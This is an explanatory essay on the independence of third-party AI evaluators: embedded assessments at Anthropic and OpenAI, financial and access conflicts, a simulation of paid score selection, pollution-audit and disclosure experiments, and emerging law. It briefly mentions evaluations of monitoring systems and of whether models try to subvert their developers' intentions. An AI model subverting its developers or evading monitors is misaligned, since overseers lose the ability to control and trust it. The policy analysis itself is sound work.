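Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, an AI business Accenture owns, leading the work. Faculty's evaluators are not Anthropic employees, but Faculty is not financially independent of Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. If Faculty's findings damaged that relationship, Accenture could lose much more than the evaluation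 fee.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, depends on OpenAI more for access than for money. It is taking no payment from OpenAI for a six-week assessment, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

The prospect of a job at an AI company can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Charnock and colleagues note that some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. An evaluation organisation can face a similar conflict if a developer might buy it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of OpenAI's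 new assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Evaluators gain little from choosing their own methods if they lack the means to use them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the computing power and model access needed to run it. It calls having both "constrained independence" and having only the first "dependent innovation". A team that controls only the design can choose every task and still be unable to finish the test if the provider withdraws access. Embedded evaluators are normally in this position because the model runs on the developer's computers.

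Evaluators may also see more than they can publish. In their summer study of OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to CNA, OpenAI could also redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. An academic who tests a released model through an ordinary account faces few restrictions on publishing but cannot see the company's internal systems.

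### Conditions that evaluators have proposed

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists model access, contingent compensation and recusal among the standard's subjects. Contingent compensation is pay that depends on the result, much like the commissions in the advice experiments. Recusal means someone with a conflict of interest steps aside.

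Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions at OpenAI in its final report. Readers will be able to compare those conditions with the standard, but OpenAI will not be obliged to improve them. A ban on contingent pay removes only the most direct financial incentive, because an evaluator paid a fixed fee would still hope for the next contract.

In September 2026, evaluators called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation in a public letter with more than 200 signatories, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. According to Tom's Guide, evaluators also argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition.

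The auditing proposal that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026 combines several safeguards:

- Auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods.
- Standard terms of engagement prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- Auditors choose their own measures and criteria, and do not simply check the company's.
- Companies can correct factual errors but cannot influence the conclusions.
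- Auditors and companies urgently explore ways of paying for audits that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

The proposal also grades audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on information from the company, while those at the highest can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible, so even an evaluator with no financial ties to a developer still has to take much of what the developer says on trust.

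### Embedded assessments in practice

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. METR and Redwood then worked at OpenAI, where they studied its monitoring system and investigated the Hugging Face breach. In November, OpenAI agreed to embedded assessments by four organisations, two of which, Apollo Research and Transluce, appear in the table.

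| Assessment | People and time | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | One person, three weeks | Part of the agent-monitoring system | Public report with redactions |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI monitoring | Two people, 21 July to 11 August | Escorts, and devices that stayed on site | Broad summary only |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face breach | Three people, six days | No queries to the model involved | Public report with redactions |
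| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Substantive talks only with approved staff, unless OpenAI is involved | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Selected models and tests | Report on released models only |

The investigation of the breach shows how much the timing of access matters. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. The material was still too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent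 at all* (2026).

These assessments examine monitoring, an incident, or whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions. None was a conventional dangerous-capability test. They are relevant to whether safeguards work, but they don't directly check a company's finding that a model is below a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks. An embedded evaluator could also check such a finding if the agreement covered it.

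### From the September promises to the November agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators and wrote that they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. A short delay can protect the public if a finding would help an attacker, but a company could also use it to withhold bad news until after a launch.

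By early October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Another source said that what a company considers a trade secret can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. The companies therefore differ most on new evaluators, whose first reports Anthropic could refuse to approve.

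On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there were no agreed standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance.

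Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". This right is an improvement on the summer study, where the evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted.

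Employees may still hesitate to speak. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the breach. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but worries that they could discourage others from talking to evaluators. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

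### Embedded evaluators may hear about the launch

The access that evaluators want makes late disclosure harder. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators talk to staff, attend relevant meetings and, where useful, read internal messages. An evaluator could learn about a launch date or a waiting customer from any of these. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators may overhear conversations outside the scope of their review, though the warning is about trade secrets rather than bias.

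Evaluators could also come to share their hosts' hopes. Someone who works at OpenAI for four months will meet people who have spent far longer on a model and want it released. Outsiders can take sides, as the forensic experts did when they favoured whichever side had hired them. No published experiment has measured whether working among a developer's staff has a similar effect.

The restrictions at OpenAI would reduce this exposure, because evaluators who cannot read Slack will hear less about customers, and those who speak only to approved staff are less likely to meet anyone from sales. But the restrictions also hide technical facts, and OpenAI decides which ones. The custodian in the late-disclosure procedure would pass those facts on.

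Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by keeping evaluators physically separate from operations unrelated to their work. Developers could adapt this measure, for example by seating evaluators near the engineers but away from the sales team. Internal messages would still be difficult to separate, because a single conversation can cover both a safety problem and a contract.

The evaluation organisation could also split its team. Some members would collect evidence inside the developer, and colleagues elsewhere would use that evidence, with the commercial details removed, to judge whether the model had crossed a threshold. The embedded members could still bias the result by ending elicitation early, and their colleagues would have less context. This arrangement is possible with a team of six, but not when the organisation sends one person for three weeks.

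Even if an evaluation team were perfectly divided, its members would know that their employer wants to be invited back. Delaying disclosure can't hide this stake from them, just as it can't hide a salary from the employee who receives it. The organisation can at least keep its testers out of fee negotiations.

### Capture through fees and access

An evaluator is captured when its dependence on a developer makes it less willing to report bad news. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe two common arrangements. The developer either voluntarily gives an evaluator access or commissions and pays for the work. The developer controls the terms in both cases.

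Refusing payment therefore solves only part of the problem. Only the developer can give an evaluator access to an unreleased model, so an unpaid evaluator who upsets the developer may not get access to the next one. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of that paper, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

METR and Redwood said that their choices in drafting, editing and redacting their report on the breach reflected a concern that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

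This does not prove that METR and Redwood were captured. They stood by their findings, and an evaluator who cares only about public safety might soften a sentence to make sure someone can investigate the next incident. But whatever the motive, readers learn less from the softer sentence. If developers had to give evaluators access, evaluators would have less reason to soften their wording.

### A simulation of evaluators that sell services

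Dave and colleagues simulated how an evaluator's business model could affect the AI market. Six AI companies compete for customers over 40 rounds, each representing about a month, while an evaluator publishes scores and investors and a regulator respond. In one version the evaluator becomes a business, which changes four things:

1. Companies can pay to submit several versions of a model and keep the best score. The companies run by AI models could make up to ten submissions a round.
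2. Companies that pay receive early information about what new tests will reward.
3. Some companies receive extra money from a parent company to spend on submissions.
4. The evaluator earns money from the fees and from investors.

The evaluator never alters a score in this simulation. Scores rise because the best of several noisy attempts is usually better than a typical one. If the average score is μ and the standard deviation is σ, Dave and colleagues approximate the expected best of N attempts as:

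μ + σ√(2 ln N)

With ten attempts, this approximation gives about 2.1 standard deviations above average. It overestimates for small numbers of attempts, and the exact figure for normally distributed scores is about 1.5.

A developer benefits from a low score on a dangerous-capability test. If ten equally honest evaluators tested the same model with independent errors, and the developer published only the lowest result, that result would be about 1.5 standard deviations below average. The developer could make a model look safer this way without influencing any evaluator, which is a good reason to require publication of every commissioned test.

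The simulation's results are mixed. Dave and colleagues ran the comparison twice with AI models making the companies' decisions, and both times selling submissions widened the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction, by an average of 0.010 on the simulation's scale. One company gained about 8 percentage points of market share while spending roughly 2 points less of its budget on safety. The market became less concentrated in these runs. It became more concentrated in 30 runs where companies followed fixed rules, but that change could easily have been chance (p ≈ 0.20).

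Two runs cannot establish the size of an effect, and Dave and colleagues use the simulation only to generate hypotheses. The simulation also leaves out the internal capability tests that developers use to decide whether to release a model. It is useful here mainly because it shows that paid access can distort published results even when the evaluator scores honestly.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

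The most direct evidence on financial independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system over two years, randomly assigning 233 of 473 plants to it and leaving the rest under the old one.

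Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and plants cut their pollution in response by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

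The experiment is strong evidence that the terms of an audit affect how honestly auditors report. But because the researchers introduced several changes together, it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeated measurements. Much of the false reporting was also probably deliberate, whereas late disclosure is meant to prevent bias that evaluators don't notice.

AI companies could copy parts of this system by paying into a common fund and having a regulator assign one of several qualified evaluators to each model. Kalkar and colleagues also propose separating who pays from who evaluates. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because a second team might need weeks to elicit a model's abilities, while a technician can return to a chimney in a day. A regulator could start with checks that take less work, such as rescoring a random sample of the first team's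 transcripts.

### Telling the public about a conflict

Developers and evaluators can also publish their financial ties and leave readers to judge. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that such disclosure can make advice worse. In their experiment, people guessed the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly from a distance, with help from an advisor who had examined it closely. Some advisors earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Some of the people guessing knew that their advisor earned more from a high guess.

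| Advisor's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4. The people guessing went about $6 below the advice instead of $3.35, but this did not fully offset the extra exaggeration. Advisors may have inflated their figures because they expected people to discount them, or felt freer to mislead someone who had received a warning.

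Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that it worked better when the people receiving advice could punish biased advisors. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) gave advisors the option of avoiding a conflict, and found that more of them did so when they would otherwise have to disclose it. Loewenstein also co-wrote the original experiment, so the later result refines his earlier finding more than it contradicts it.

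An AI evaluator can often avoid a conflict of interest, as Transluce did by refusing payment, but depending on the developer for access is harder to avoid. If the evaluator discloses that dependence, readers will know to be careful, but they will seldom know how much to discount a finding that a model is safe. Disclosure is more useful when it describes a specific limitation, such as a request for data that the developer refused.

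### What the law requires

Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The Code makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe, and for developers that have searched for a suitable evaluator without finding one.

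Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect, by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year from 2028. They must also publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A compliance audit is narrower than a new capability test, since an auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework without repeating the elicitation.

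California has focused on the evaluators. According to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 813, which the state passed in September 2026, lets a state agency designate organisations as independent verifiers if they demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods". These organisations need the designation by 2028, but the law does not require developers to use them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

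The White House accord that several AI companies signed in September also includes independent evaluation, but it is voluntary and does not specify how evaluators should work.

Charnock, Kalkar and their co-authors describe these laws and the EU Code as regulating who evaluates a model, how often, and with what qualifications. None of the provisions they describe controls what evaluators know about a launch or when they learn it. When California's agency assesses an organisation's documented methods, it could ask when the organisation's testers receive commercial information. In Illinois, a developer could write a rule on late disclosure into its published framework, and the annual auditor could then check whether the company followed it.
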